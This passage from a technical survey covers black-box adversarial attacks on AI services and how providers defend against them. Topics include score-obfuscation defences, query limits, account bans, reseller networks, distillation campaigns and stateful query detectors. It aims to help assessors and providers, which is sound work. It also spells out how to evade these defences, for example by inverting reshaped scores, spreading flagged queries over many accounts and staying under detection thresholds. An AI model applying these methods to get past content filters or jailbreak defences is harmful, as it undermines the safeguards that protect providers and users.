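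The exact counts are less certain than the ranking. The researchers stopped each attack after 2,000 queries, which affects any average near a thousand. They describe the gain from probabilities and reasoning together as roughly a factor of ten in one place and ten to a hundred in another. One of their two adaptive attacks, GCG, normally computes gradients from a model's weights, which an outside attacker can't do. They got the reasoning from GPT-4o mini and OLMo 2 by asking the models to think step by step, so it may differ from the reasoning that newer models are trained to produce.

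They also found that making answers less random reduced the leakage and raised the number of queries an attack needed. They lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 and, separately, restricted the choice of tokens to the most likely ones. A provider could enforce these settings, but all users would then get less varied answers. Less random replies also make it easier for an attacker to compare two prompts, so a provider should test the effect on its own model.

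### Random noise and averaging

Adding random noise to scores hides small differences, but an attacker can send the same input repeatedly and average the replies. If the noise is independent each time, averaging n replies divides its typical size by √n. To bring the noise down to the size of the difference that the attacker wants to see, they need about

repeats = (noise / difference)².

If two scores differ by 0.001 and the noise is 0.02, an attacker must average 400 repeats of each query to reduce the noise to the size of the difference. Even then, comparing the two averages gives the right order only about three times in four. An attacker whose larger step creates a difference of 0.01 needs only four repeats for the same reliability. Gradient estimators such as NES may not need to repeat an image, because they already average over many directions.

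*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) measured the effect of averaging repeated queries on several noise defences. One of them adds slight noise to every image before the model classifies it. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with this defence, Square Attack succeeded 57% of the time with one query per step and 97% with 25 repeats per step. With 100 repeats the rate fell to 84%, probably because the query limit left too few steps. The defence also reduced accuracy for honest users by 0.8 percentage points at this noise level and 3.4 at twice the level.

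A provider can stop attackers from gaining anything by repeating an identical query if it fixes the noise for each input, for example by computing it from the input and a secret key. The same image then always gets the same score, which honest users may also prefer. But an attacker can still get fresh noise by changing one pixel by one brightness step, so 400 near-copies are as useful as 400 repeats would be without fixed noise. If the provider gives near-copies the same noise, it cancels out when the attacker subtracts one score from another. Fixed noise is therefore most useful alongside a system that detects series of near-identical queries.

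Noise that changes only the scores does not affect label-only attacks. Noise can hinder these attacks if it sometimes changes the label, but then some honest users also get the wrong answer.

### Scores that mislead the attacker

Other defences alter the scores to mislead attackers who follow them. An influential early version is Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), from 2022. Its simplest form divides the possible margins into intervals and reverses the scale within each one. When a change to the image lowers the true margin a little, the reported margin rises, and an ordinary attack rejects the change. An attacker who knows this can look for changes that raise the reported margin instead.

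A later form of AAA uses a wavy curve that leads the attacker in the right direction in some places and the wrong direction in others. Dashtbani and colleagues countered it with an attack that reverses direction whenever it has made no progress for ten steps. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, this raised the success rate of Square Attack from 46% to 81%. The average successful attack took 2,946 queries instead of 115, so the defence still slowed the attacker.

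Three defences from 2026 are meant to do better without changing the predicted class. Dashtbani and colleagues propose Random Logit Scaling. *Dashed Line Defense*, by Fu, Guo and Luo, proposes a discontinuous version of the AAA curve. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, by Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, uses the model's own gradients to choose misleading scores. The table shows how well Square Attack did against each defence in untargeted attacks with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05. The last column gives the highest success rate among the adaptive attacks the researchers tried.

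| Defence | Target | Query budget | Success without defence | Success with defence | Best adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dashed Line Defense | WideResNet-50, ImageNet | 2,500 | 98% | 28% | 39% |
| Random Logit Scaling | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 100% | 60% | 74% |
| Gradient Confusion | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 1,000 | 98% | 34% | 30% |

The targets and budgets differ, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. None of the three reduced the accuracy of the predicted class, but all of them distort the scores.

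**Dashed Line Defense** divides the margin between the top two logits into intervals of length τ. Within each interval, the reported margin jumps between an upper line, which rises with the true margin, and a lower line, which falls as the true margin rises. This is meant to keep the attacker from knowing which line a reply comes from, and therefore whether to look for higher or lower values.

Anyone who knows the settings can tell which line a reported margin came from, because the upper line always lies above a fixed point in the interval and the lower line always lies below it. Fu and colleagues used τ = 6 and put the dividing point at 30% of the interval, or 1.8. A true margin of 8 lies in the interval from 6 to 12, and the defence reports it as either 9.2 or 7.2. A report of 9.2 is 3.2 above the start of the interval, so it comes from the upper line, and the attacker computes 6 + (3.2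 − 1.8)/0.7 = 8. A report of 7.2 is 1.2 above the start, so it comes from the lower line, and the attacker computes 6 + (1.8 − 1.2)/0.3 = 8. If the service returns probabilities instead of logits, the logarithm of the ratio of the top two gives the same margin. Fu and colleagues did not test this attack. A provider could keep the settings secret, but the attacker might estimate them from jumps in the reported margins.

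The adaptive tests were also too weak to show much. The strongest used simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse image to escape a dead end. Under this attack, the defended classifier was right on 60.9% of images and the undefended one on 58.1%. Ordinary Square Attack cut the undefended classifier's accuracy to 1.6%, so the result mostly shows that this form of annealing is a poor attack.

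Fu and colleagues explain why they avoided a version that chooses between the two lines at random. An attacker could repeat a query until both values had appeared and then use the larger one, which always moves in the right direction. Fu and colleagues say this would take five queries per image when both lines are equally likely, but the correct average is three.

The defence can make scores much less useful to the customers who rely on them. With these settings, it reports a true margin of 5.9 as 0.03. If there were only two classes, the model's 99.7% confidence would appear as 51%.

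**Random Logit Scaling** multiplies all the logits by one random number, drawn anew for each query from a range such as 0.5 to 10. The order of the classes stays the same, but the gaps between their scores grow or shrink unpredictably. The defence also makes the model's confidence scores less reliable, raising the average gap between confidence and accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 2.7% to about 4%.

Averaging over repeated queries weakens this defence. In the adaptive tests, the attack succeeded 40% of the time with one query per step, 55% with ten and 74% with a hundred. A more efficient attack may be to use the ratio between logit gaps, which scaling does not change. If the top three logits are 8, 6 and 3, the gaps from the first to the other two are 2 and 5. Multiplying the logits by 4 makes the gaps 8 and 20, but the ratio is still 0.4. The ratio reaches zero when the second class catches up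 with the first, so an attacker could try to lower it without repeating any query. Dashtbani and colleagues did not try this, although in their setting the attacker receives the scaled logits and could compute the ratio directly. If a service returned rounded probabilities instead, a very large multiplier would turn them into ones and zeros and hide the ratio, but customers would effectively get only a label.

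**Gradient Confusion** computes how each logit changes with the input, then searches for scores whose apparent gradient differs as much as possible from the true one. This makes the model about 15% slower. Over 1,000 ImageNet images, the changes to all the class probabilities added up to an average of 0.58 per image, which is the total change if the top probability falls from 0.90 to 0.61 and the other classes share the difference. The four other defences that Javeri and colleagues measured averaged between 0.11 and 0.33. The 0.58 average also exceeds the method's nominal limit of 0.5, probably because the method adjusts the scores again after the search.

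Their two adaptive attacks succeeded on 24% and 30% of images, while ordinary Square Attack succeeded on 34%, still the highest rate against the defended model. One adaptive attack averages repeated replies, which doesn't help against a defence that returns the same scores each time. The other reverses direction, as in the attack on AAA. Nobody has yet shown how well an attack built for this defence would work.

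The researchers also measured the angle between the true gradient and the gradient implied by the defended scores. For ten ImageNet images, it ranged from about 25 to 84 degrees and was often around 50. At 50 degrees, a small step in the implied direction makes 64% as much progress as a step along the true gradient. NES succeeds with estimates that are almost perpendicular to the true gradient, so these angles alone can't explain why success fell from 98% to 34%. The scores may also change abruptly between neighbouring images, which would disrupt this attack without moving the boundary further away.

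None of the three defences affects label-only attacks, which use only the predicted class, because the defences are designed never to change that class. Fu and colleagues write that their defence neither helps nor harms in that setting, and Dashtbani and colleagues say that theirs is not effective there. An attacker who meets such a defence can therefore ignore the scores and use a label-only attack. These attacks no longer need the thousands of queries that Dashtbani and colleagues attribute to them. ADBA-md, described earlier, almost always fooled a ResNet-50 classifier at the same bound, with a median of 273 queries, whereas Square Attack succeeded at most 60% of the time against a ResNet-50 with Random Logit Scaling.

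At best, therefore, these defences leave a service as exposed as one that returns only labels. A provider whose customers don't use scores can get the same protection by not returning them, which takes no extra computation. Reshaped scores make sense only for customers who need some indication of confidence and can tolerate large errors in it.

### Testing a limit on feedback

An assessor should first check whether the interface withholds what the provider thinks it does. The assessor should try every setting with every kind of output, because combining two of OpenAI's features made extraction much cheaper. The assessor should also check older versions of the interface, error messages and stored logs, which may still contain the full scores.

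The next step is to run a label-only attack on the same images, with the same perturbation bound and query budget as the score-based attack. If the label-only attack does better, the scores are misleading the score-based attack and the model itself is no more robust. A provider can check this more directly by creating adversarial examples on an undefended copy of its model and sending them to the protected service. If the defence never changes the label, all of them will still work.

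Any adaptive attack should also be run without the defence. If it does much worse than the ordinary attack on the undefended model, as simulated annealing did, its failure against the defence is weak evidence that the defence works. The assessor should then list each step the defence applies to a score and try to reverse it. Averaging can reduce noise, inverting a fixed curve recovers the original value, and taking ratios cancels a common multiplier.

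An attack success rate that stops rising as the query budget grows is another warning sign. When Random Logit Scaling used its widest range of multipliers, Square Attack's success rate was 44.5% after 1,000 queries and 46.2% after 10,000. Dashtbani and colleagues interpret this as genuine robustness, but the attack may have got stuck. If an unusually small multiplier once made the margin look tiny, the attack will reject nearly every later image, even those that are improvements. The assessor can test this by resending the current best image at each step and comparing the new image's score with that fresh score.

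The assessor can also loosen the perturbation bound. When Dashtbani and colleagues doubled it to 0.1, Square Attack's success against the CIFAR-10 classifier with multipliers between 0.5 and 10 rose from 60% to 94%. If success stays low even when the attack is allowed to change the image beyond recognition, the attack is broken.

A defence can harm honest users even if it leaves accuracy unchanged, so this harm needs a separate test. The assessor should take the decisions that customers base on the scores, such as sending every scan above 5% to a specialist, and count how many change when the defence is switched on.

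## Limiting the number, rate and price of queries

Some attacks need only a label, so a provider that returns only labels may still want to limit how many queries people send. To judge such a limit, an assessor has to convert an attack's query count into the time, money and accounts the attack would need.

The table does this for three attacks on image classifiers. The limit of 60 queries a minute is invented. The price, at least $2.40 per thousand queries, is the one Ilyas and colleagues gave in 2018 for Clarifai's detector of sexual images. The last column uses the published limit of 2,400 posts a day that the social network X allowed each account in 2024, according to *Rewriting the Budget*.

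| Attack | Queries | Time at 60 a minute | Price | Time at 2,400 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS, label only | 328 | 5.5 minutes | $0.79 | Less than a day |
| NES, all scores | 11,550 | 3.2 hours | $28 | 4.8 days |
| Label-only attack from 2018 | 2.7 million | 31 days | $6,480 | 3.1 years |

An attacker who splits the queries across 100 accounts cuts the 31 days to 7.5 hours and the 3.1 years to 11 days. The total price stays the same unless each new account comes with free queries. Clarifai charged only after the first 2,500 queries, so if every account got that allowance, five accounts could have made the 11,550 queries for free.

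Extra accounts save time only when the attacker can send queries in parallel. The time an attack takes is roughly the larger of

queries / (accounts × limit per account) and rounds × reply time,

where a round is a batch of queries that don't depend on one another's replies. The 2018 label-only attack sends large batches, so 100 accounts help it a lot. RayS chooses nearly every query after seeing the previous reply. If a reply takes one second, its 328 queries take five and a half minutes with one account or with a hundred, and a limit of 60 a minute doesn't slow it at all. To stretch the attack to a month, the provider would have to allow each account about 11 queries a day.

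Raising the price is even worse at deterring attackers without harming ordinary customers. To make 328 queries cost $1,000, the provider would have to charge about $3 for each, and a customer who checks a million pictures a month would pay about $3 million instead of $2,400.

Language model services usually charge by the token, so the cost of an attack also depends on the length of the prompts and answers. Suppose a service charges $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens (both prices are invented). A query with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs 1.75 cents, and 10,000 such queries cost $175. An attacker who needs only the first token of each answer can cut the answer off there and pay about $50. A search that succeeds after 24 full-length queries, about PAIR's average against GPT-4, costs 42 cents.

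### What a limit applies to

A per-minute limit restricts how fast a user can send queries, while a quota restricts the total. A quota that resets every day is also a rate limit, but over a longer period. An attacker limited to 60 queries a minute can still send 86,400 a day. An honest customer who uploads 900 holiday photographs at once would exceed that per-minute limit but stay within a quota of 1,000 a day. Per-minute limits help keep servers from overloading, but they mostly inconvenience people who need results quickly, and many attackers can wait.

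The provider should also count replies rather than requests, since one request to an interface such as OpenAI's Decisions can carry hundreds of questions.

Who or what the limit applies to matters most, because attackers can spread their queries over some of these and not others.

| Limit applies to | How an attacker gets around it |
|---|---|
| An account | Opens or buys more accounts |
| A payment card or network address | Uses more cards, or routes traffic through other people's connections |
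| A verified person | Pays people to register, or buys access from a reseller |
| The target of the attack | Moves to a different target |

Login systems use the last kind. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* points out that these systems lock the account and raise an alert after a few wrong passwords, while researchers usually allow unlimited guesses in attacks on AI models. Because the lock is on the victim's account, the attacker gains nothing by guessing from many addresses. A bank that identifies customers by their faces can limit failed scans per customer in the same way. But anyone can lock a customer out on purpose by failing repeatedly, and a thief who doesn't care whose account it is can stay under the limit by trying each customer only once or twice.

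An attack on an image filter involves no victim's account that the provider could lock. To limit attempts per target, the provider would have to detect that 300 uploads from 25 accounts are versions of one picture.

### Evidence from large networks of accounts

The best evidence on how easily attackers get accounts comes from distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company that copies a model this way has to get past the same limits as an attacker, though it isn't trying to make the model fail.

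In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. Much of the access came through commercial resellers. One ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

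In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter to US lawmakers. Anthropic cited nearly 25,000 fake accounts and 28.8 million exchanges in the letter, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*. Anthropic called it the largest known attack of its kind on the company, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026).

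The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports a later and larger figure from Anthropic, which attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. At that peak, the average account sent fewer than 860 a day, about 1% of what a limit of 60 a minute allows. Some accounts may have sent far more than others, but a per-minute limit would hardly have affected the average one. Under a quota of 100 a day, the operators would have needed about 30,000 accounts to reach the same peak, not many more than the nearly 25,000 reported in the June letter.

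These numbers come from the company that was attacked, and the accused all had strong motives and plenty of money. A lone attacker with a banned picture doesn't have 20,000 accounts or need that many. But resellers already run such networks of accounts, so the attacker may be able to rent a small part of one.

Attackers can also spread queries across providers. The NSA, CISA and FBI warned about this in their September 2026 advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. According to the advisory, the companies reached American models through the developers' own interfaces, through cloud platforms and through services that combine many models and hide who is asking. When one route closed, their software automatically switched to another. If three providers sell the same model and each applies a separate quota of the same size,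 an attacker who uses all three can send three times as many queries as one quota allows.

Accounts run by the same attacker can share recognisable patterns. Anthropic noticed that the accounts it linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. If a provider can link accounts, it can ban the whole group for the behaviour of one, so the attacker also has to pay for separate cards and addresses and run the accounts on different schedules.

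### Flagged queries and bans

A provider that runs a filter can make flagged queries much more expensive than others by banning accounts that collect too many flags. In the cost model of Debenedetti and colleagues, described in the first section, this is the extra cost of a flagged query.

The table gives their counts for attacks on an ImageNet classifier. The last column assumes that the provider bans an account at its tenth flag.

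| Attack | Distance reached | All queries | Flagged | Accounts used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | ℓ2 of 10 | 9,731 | 4,975 | 498 |
| Boundary Attack | ℓ2 of 10 | 4,555 | 3,843 | 385 |
| Sign-OPT | ℓ2 of 10 | 2,873 | 1,528 | 153 |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ2 of 10 | 1,752 | 953 | 96 |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 3,591 | 1,789 | 179 |
| RayS | ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 328 | 244 | 25 |

Each row covers an attack on one picture. RayS took less than six minutes and 79 cents in the earlier table, but with the ban it uses up 25 accounts.

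Score-based attacks do worse under this rule because they usually start from the banned picture. Nearly every query before the last gets flagged, so a search of 1,000 queries would use about 100 accounts. A transfer attack does better because the attacker sends the target only the finished picture.

Researchers disagree about whether an attacker can train a surrogate on the target's own replies without having any queries flagged. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* suggests that harmless queries are enough. Debenedetti and colleagues think the attacker also needs examples that the target flags. They are probably right about most filters, since "allowed" replies alone don't show where the boundary lies. An attacker could partly make up for the lack of flagged examples by labelling obviously banned pictures without querying the target.

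### Trading flags for ordinary queries

Debenedetti and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to collect fewer flags. Suppose there are 1,000 small steps between an allowed landscape and a banned picture. Bisection finds the boundary in about ten queries, of which about five are flagged. An attacker can instead start at the landscape and move one step at a time until a query is flagged. This produces only one flag but can take 1,000 queries. As a compromise, the attacker can move 32 steps at a time until the first flag, then return to the last allowed picture and continue in single steps. This produces two flags and takes at most about 64 queries. The idea comes from a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall while breaking as few eggs as possible.

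This works well for RayS, which spends most of its queries on measuring distances. The redesigned version can also stop measuring once the distance has fallen by 10%, often before it reaches a blocked picture. Across three tasks, it collected 2.1 to 2.4 times fewer flags and made 2.1 to 3.4 times as many unflagged queries. On ImageNet, the flags fell from 244 to 103, so the attack would use 11 accounts instead of 25. With the two-stage search, RayS collected 1.8 times fewer flags and made 8% fewer unflagged queries than the original. An assessor who relies on the figure of 244 flags therefore overestimates how many the attack has to collect, even if the attacker wants to send no extra queries.

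HopSkipJump is much harder to change. Most of its queries check random directions close to the boundary, where about half of the replies are "blocked" whatever the attacker does. Each check gives one bit, so the attacker learns about two bits per flag. A step-by-step search through 1,000 positions gives about ten bits for a single flag, so the researchers replaced the checks with full distance measurements. These take so many queries that flags fell only by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8, while unflagged queries rose by a factor of 350 to 1,400.

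On ImageNet, this change cuts flagged queries from 953 to about 610 but raises unflagged queries from about 800 to about 1.1 million. That is about 3,300 extra queries for each flag avoided, so the change lowers the attacker's total cost only if a flagged query costs at least 3,300 times as much as an ordinary one. Debenedetti and colleagues put this threshold at roughly 1,000 times.

They estimated the real ratio from two platforms' published rules in 2023. Meta restricted an account for one day after seven violations, for 30 days after ten, and more harshly after that. X suspended accounts after "repeated violations", which they guessed meant five to ten. Since an account could also post thousands of harmless pictures, they concluded that a flagged query should count as much as 1,000 to 10,000 ordinary queries.

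X's numbers support only the lower end of that range. An account can make 7,200 posts in three days, which is about 1,000 for each of seven flags. Reaching 10,000 per flag would take a month of posting at the limit, and the researchers assume that an attack should take no more than a few days. At a ratio of 1,000, the redesigned RayS is clearly worth using, but the redesigned HopSkipJump isn't.

The redesigned version of RayS also drew fewer flags against a commercial detector of sexual images. The original attack needed 225 queries, 172 of which were flagged, while the redesigned one needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. On a platform that allowed seven flags per account, the original would need 25 accounts and the redesigned one 12. These account totals are projections, because the detector is sold to people who want to check such images and its owner did not punish flagged queries.

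### Attacks that count both costs

*Rewriting the Budget* argues that the redesigned attacks wrongly treat unflagged queries as free. It describes a version of HopSkipJump that makes about a million unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones. If X banned each account after ten flags, the hundred flagged queries would use up ten accounts. Sending the million unflagged queries in one day would take about 400 accounts, at 2,400 posts each.

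The figure of 400 assumes that the attacker wants to finish in a day. An account that reaches its daily limit can resume the next day, so 40 accounts could send the million queries in about ten days. The ImageNet measurements of Debenedetti and colleagues also imply a lower ratio, about 185,000 unflagged queries per hundred flags. The 61 accounts needed for the flags in that experiment could send all the unflagged queries in about eight days, provided the attacker spread the flags evenly so that no account was banned early. The objection still holds for attackers who need to finish quickly and for services that charge for each query.

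The paper's method adjusts the search to the ratio between the costs of flagged and unflagged queries. If a flagged query costs four times as much as an unflagged one, the attacker tests a point one fifth of the way from the allowed picture to the banned one, instead of the midpoint. If the costs are equal, the method is ordinary bisection, and if a flagged query is infinitely expensive, it becomes the step-by-step search. At a ratio of 1,000, bisection costs about 2.5 times as much as this method.

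A second change reduces the number of blocked queries needed to estimate gradients. The attacker moves the centre of the random tests from the boundary further into the allowed region and gives the rarer blocked replies more weight in the average. If 90% of the tests pass, each block gets a weight of 0.9 and each pass a weight of 0.1. HopSkipJump can then still use one query per check.

In one experiment on ImageNet pictures, a flagged query used 1,000 units of an attack's budget and an unflagged one used 1. Each attack had 250,000 units, enough for about 250 flagged queries at most. HopSkipJump reached a median ℓ2 distance of 23.7 in its original form and 12.3 with both changes. The changes also reduced the median distance from 10.0 to 6.2 for CGBA, a newer attack that searches along curves. They made little difference when a flagged query used only two or five times as many units as an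 unflagged one.

The original CGBA is more worrying for a provider. It reached a distance of 10 with at most about 250 flags. In the experiments of Debenedetti and colleagues, HopSkipJump needed 953 flags to get that far, and about 610 after they redesigned it to be stealthier. The two sets of experiments may differ in other ways, but it seems that choosing a better attack can save more flags than making an older one stealthy. If a provider banned accounts after ten flags, an attacker would lose about 25 accounts with CGBA, compared with 96 with the original HopSkipJump.

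### What an account costs

Needing 25 accounts may or may not be a serious obstacle, depending on their price. Each flag adds a cost of roughly the price of an account divided by the number of flags an account survives. If an account costs 50 cents and survives ten flags, each flag costs 5 cents and the 25 accounts cost $12.50. If an identity check raises the price to $40, each flag costs $4 and the accounts cost $1,000. Both prices are invented, so an assessor should find out the price of accounts on the actual service.

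Besides raising the price of an attack, an identity check can let the provider tie a ban to a person. That person can't simply register again, so the attacker has to find someone else to register. The check may also take a day or two, though an attacker can prepare accounts in advance. It also burdens honest users, some of whom have no suitable documents or don't want to hand them over.

How hard it is for attackers to get an account depends on the easiest route available. Anthropic says that attackers most often opened fraudulent accounts through its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, and that it has tightened verification for all three. Stricter checks on ordinary customers would have achieved little while attackers could still get accounts easily through these programmes.

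Resellers can undercut the official price too. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) describes Chinese services that pass requests on to American models. The cheapest one Lenhard tracked charged 97.8% less than the official price, which would reduce the cost of a $175 search to less than $4. Another package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $60. Lenhard gives the rate as 13 cents of usage per dollar spent, but he seems to have confused the currencies, because the package costs 0.13 yuan per dollar of usage. These prices come from a single blog post, and a buyer can't easily tell whether a reseller passes requests to the model it advertises.

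A reseller may also protect its customers from bans. Flags count against the reseller's accounts, which are the ones the provider sees, and the reseller replaces those accounts and spreads the cost across all its customers. An attacker who sends 244 flagged queries through a busy reseller might lose nothing.

Free trials are another weak point. Lenhard, who previously worked on a service that gave customers access to several AI models, saw people open accounts in bulk to collect its free credit. A provider that gives each new account 100 free queries pays for the first 100 queries of every replacement account an attacker opens. The provider can reduce this cost by giving new accounts low limits and raising them over time, but attackers can let accounts age before using them.

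### The cost to honest users

A strict ban can lock out honest users when the filter makes mistakes. Suppose the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless pictures. A photographer who uploads 1,000 pictures a month gets ten false flags a month on average, and has about a 54% chance of reaching the ten-flag limit in the first month. Someone who uploads 100 a month will almost certainly keep their account through the first month, but will probably lose it within a year if flags never expire.

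If flags expire after a month, occasional users are safe from bans, but an attacker can also collect nine flags on every account each month, one short of a ban. The attacker could then spread the 244 flags that RayS triggers over 28 accounts without losing any account, and reuse the accounts the next month.

A provider could instead ban accounts when the share of their queries that are flagged exceeds a set limit. This is fairer to the photographer, whose share stays at 1%, but an attacker can lower the share by uploading harmless pictures. Bringing RayS down from 74% flagged to 20% takes about 900 of them, which are easy to upload on a service that allows thousands of posts a day. A provider could combine the two rules and send heavy users who reach ten flags to a human reviewer before banning them. The reviewer would see holiday photographs in the photographer's account and hundreds of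 distorted copies of one banned picture in the attacker's.

Volume limits have a similar problem. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may send 100,000 queries a day from one account on behalf of 10,000 customers, while the accounts in the Alibaba case averaged fewer than 860. No threshold on volume alone would block those accounts without also blocking the company. The US agencies recommend watching for signs that are harder to explain innocently, such as a new account that immediately uses its full allowance, or a personal subscription with as much traffic as a large business. Some honest customers, such as a start-up moving an existing product to a new provider, will still show these signs.

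People whose work involves harmful material are also likely to hit limits on the number of flagged queries. For example, a moderator testing whether a filter catches banned pictures will mostly send queries that get flagged. The provider can give such users a separate allowance, but must then verify them carefully, since attackers have used security research as one route to gain access to Claude.

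### Attacks that someone has to find only once

Query limits work best when an attacker needs a new search for every success. This is nearly true of Best-of-N, since its successful prompts rarely work again. If the provider flags every failed attempt and bans an account after ten flags, an attacker who needs 100 attempts per request loses about ten accounts on each request, or about 500 accounts on 50 requests.

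A reusable prompt spreads the cost of finding it over many requests. Suppose that finding one takes 10,000 queries, half of them flagged, and uses up 500 accounts at $10 each. The $5,000 total may well deter someone who wants a single answer. But if the prompt then works on 1,000 requests, the accounts cost $5 per answer, and over 100,000 requests they cost 5 cents. Each use takes one unflagged query, so the users stay well within any quota that an honest customer could tolerate.

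The person who searches for an attack and the people who use it can also be different. If one person pays the $5,000 and publishes the prompt, others can use it without searching. Anyone can likewise copy an altered picture and upload it again.

If an attacker spends $5,000 on accounts to find a working prompt and the provider blocks that prompt after 100 uses, each answer has cost $50. Banning accounts after ten flags could therefore be a strong deterrent if the service blocks new jailbreaks within hours, but a weak one if it takes months.

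## Detecting an attack from its sequence of queries

An attacker searching for an adversarial example sends the target hundreds or thousands of versions of one input, while most honest users send largely unrelated inputs. A provider can therefore look for attacks by comparing queries instead of judging each one alone. Researchers call this stateful detection because the detector has to remember earlier queries. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) reports that in three attacks on ImageNet pictures, the average ℓ2 distance between consecutive queries was 20 to 380 times smaller than the distance between two randomly chosen photographs.

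This approach cannot stop a transfer attack, in which the target receives only the finished picture. It also misses an attacker who will accept any mistake. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) point out in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* that their classifier was right on 92% of pictures, so someone who sends it unrelated photographs will find an error after about 13.

### The parts of a detector

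A detector uses a feature extractor to turn each query into a short description that changes little when the input changes slightly. It stores these descriptions and uses a similarity rule to compare each new one with those of past queries. If two descriptions are closer than a set threshold, the detector responds, for example by rejecting the query or banning the account.

Comparing the pictures pixel by pixel would be simpler, but it works badly because shifting a photograph slightly can change most of its pixel values while it still looks the same. It is also slow. Li, Shan and colleagues needed 23 minutes to compare one ImageNet picture with a million earlier ones on a six-core server.

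The table compares the first detector built for these attacks with Blacklight, which followed a year later.

| Part | Chen, Carlini and Wagner | Blacklight |
|---|---|---|
| Feature extractor | A trained network that outputs 256 numbers | 50 hashes of coarsened pixel values |
| Store | One per account | One for all users |
| Similarity rule | Average distance to the 50 nearest past queries | Most hashes shared with any one past query |
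| Threshold | Set so that 0.1% of the training pictures would trigger it | More than 25 of the 50 hashes |
| Response | Ban the account | Reject the query |

### A separate store for each account

Chen, Carlini and Wagner trained their network on pairs of pictures. Some pairs were a picture and an altered copy of it, for instance rotated or brightened, and others were two different pictures. Training lowered the sum

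(distance between the copies)² + max(0, m² − (distance between the different pictures)²),

where the distances are between the network's outputs. The first term pulls copies together. The second pushes different pictures apart until they are a distance m from each other, after which it is zero.

In a test on a CIFAR-10 classifier that returned only labels, the Boundary Attack needed 14,720 queries on average and triggered 288 detections, and the label-only version of NES needed 325,200 and triggered 6,377. The detector flagged each attack about once every 51 queries. This is the highest rate it can reach, because it needs 50 past queries for a comparison and clears the account's stored queries after each detection.

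The number of accounts an attacker loses is therefore roughly the number of queries divided by 51. In 2019, an attack on one image would have lost hundreds of accounts. An attack that needs 328 queries, as RayS did on an ImageNet classifier, would lose six. An attacker who switches accounts after every 50 queries would need seven accounts for the same attack and would never trigger the detector.

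An attacker can also try to disguise the queries, for example by randomly changing the brightness of each one. NES still triggered 481 detections when these changes were strong, but only 60 when the detector compared raw pixels instead of using the trained network. The most effective disguise used another network that the researchers trained for the purpose. With it, NES succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 detections.

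### One store for everyone

Blacklight divides each pixel value by 50 and drops the remainder, so 120 and 125 both become 2. It then computes a hash of every stretch of 20 consecutive values (50 for larger pictures). A hash is a fixed-length code that changes completely if any value in the stretch changes. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values and so 3,053 overlapping stretches. Blacklight keeps the 50 largest hashes as the picture's fingerprint. It mixes a secret random value into every hash so that an attacker can't predict which stretches the fingerprint will include.

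If a small change to the picture moves ten values to a different level, at most 200 of the 3,053 hashes change, because each value lies in at most 20 stretches. About 47 of the 50 hashes in the fingerprint should then stay the same, far above the threshold of 25.

Li, Shan and colleagues ran both detectors on CIFAR-10. In the last column of the table, the service rejects flagged queries but bans nobody, and the attacker can make up to 100,000 queries.

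| Attack | Detector | Average queries before detection | Share of queries flagged | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, with scores | Chen, Carlini and Wagner | 52 | 1.8% | 97% |
| NES, with scores | Blacklight | 2 | 98.4% | 0% |
| Boundary Attack | Chen, Carlini and Wagner | 54 | 1.0% | 82% |
| Boundary Attack | Blacklight | 28 | 68.8% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | Chen, Carlini and Wagner | 52 | 1.7% | 100% |
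| HopSkipJump | Blacklight | 6 | 96.4% | 0% |

The comparison is a little unfair to the older detector. Its design allows at most one detection per 51 queries, or about 2%, and it came close to that limit. It relies on a ban to stop the attacking account, and this test removed the ban. But the test does represent an attacker with plenty of accounts, against whom keeping a separate store of queries for each account is of little use.

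Blacklight wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of benign pictures. It stores a fingerprint of 50 × 32 = 1,600 bytes for each query, or about 16 gigabytes for ten million queries. The older detector needs only 512 bytes per query. At that size, Chen, Carlini and Wagner calculated, a customer who sent Google's Cloud Vision service 1,800 pictures a minute for 100 hours would fill 5.5 gigabytes. The detectors differ more in search time, which stays nearly constant for Blacklight as the number of stored queries grows but rises in proportion to that number for the older detector.

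### What a shared store gives up

When all users share one store, an honest upload can match a stranger's. If a thousand people post the same joke picture on the same day, Blacklight accepts the first copy and rejects the other 999. A provider could fix this for exact copies by returning the earlier answer, which gives an attacker no new information. Cropped and recompressed copies are harder to handle because they look like the small variations in an attacker's search. Someone could also get a company's new advertisement rejected by uploading it before the company does.

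When the detector is wrong, rejecting a query harms an honest user less than a ban, because the user loses one reply but keeps the account. However, the attacker learns immediately which query was too similar to earlier ones. Chen, Carlini and Wagner suggest delaying a ban by a random number of queries to hide which one triggered it. A provider that rejects queries can't delay in the same way without answering some of the attacker's queries.

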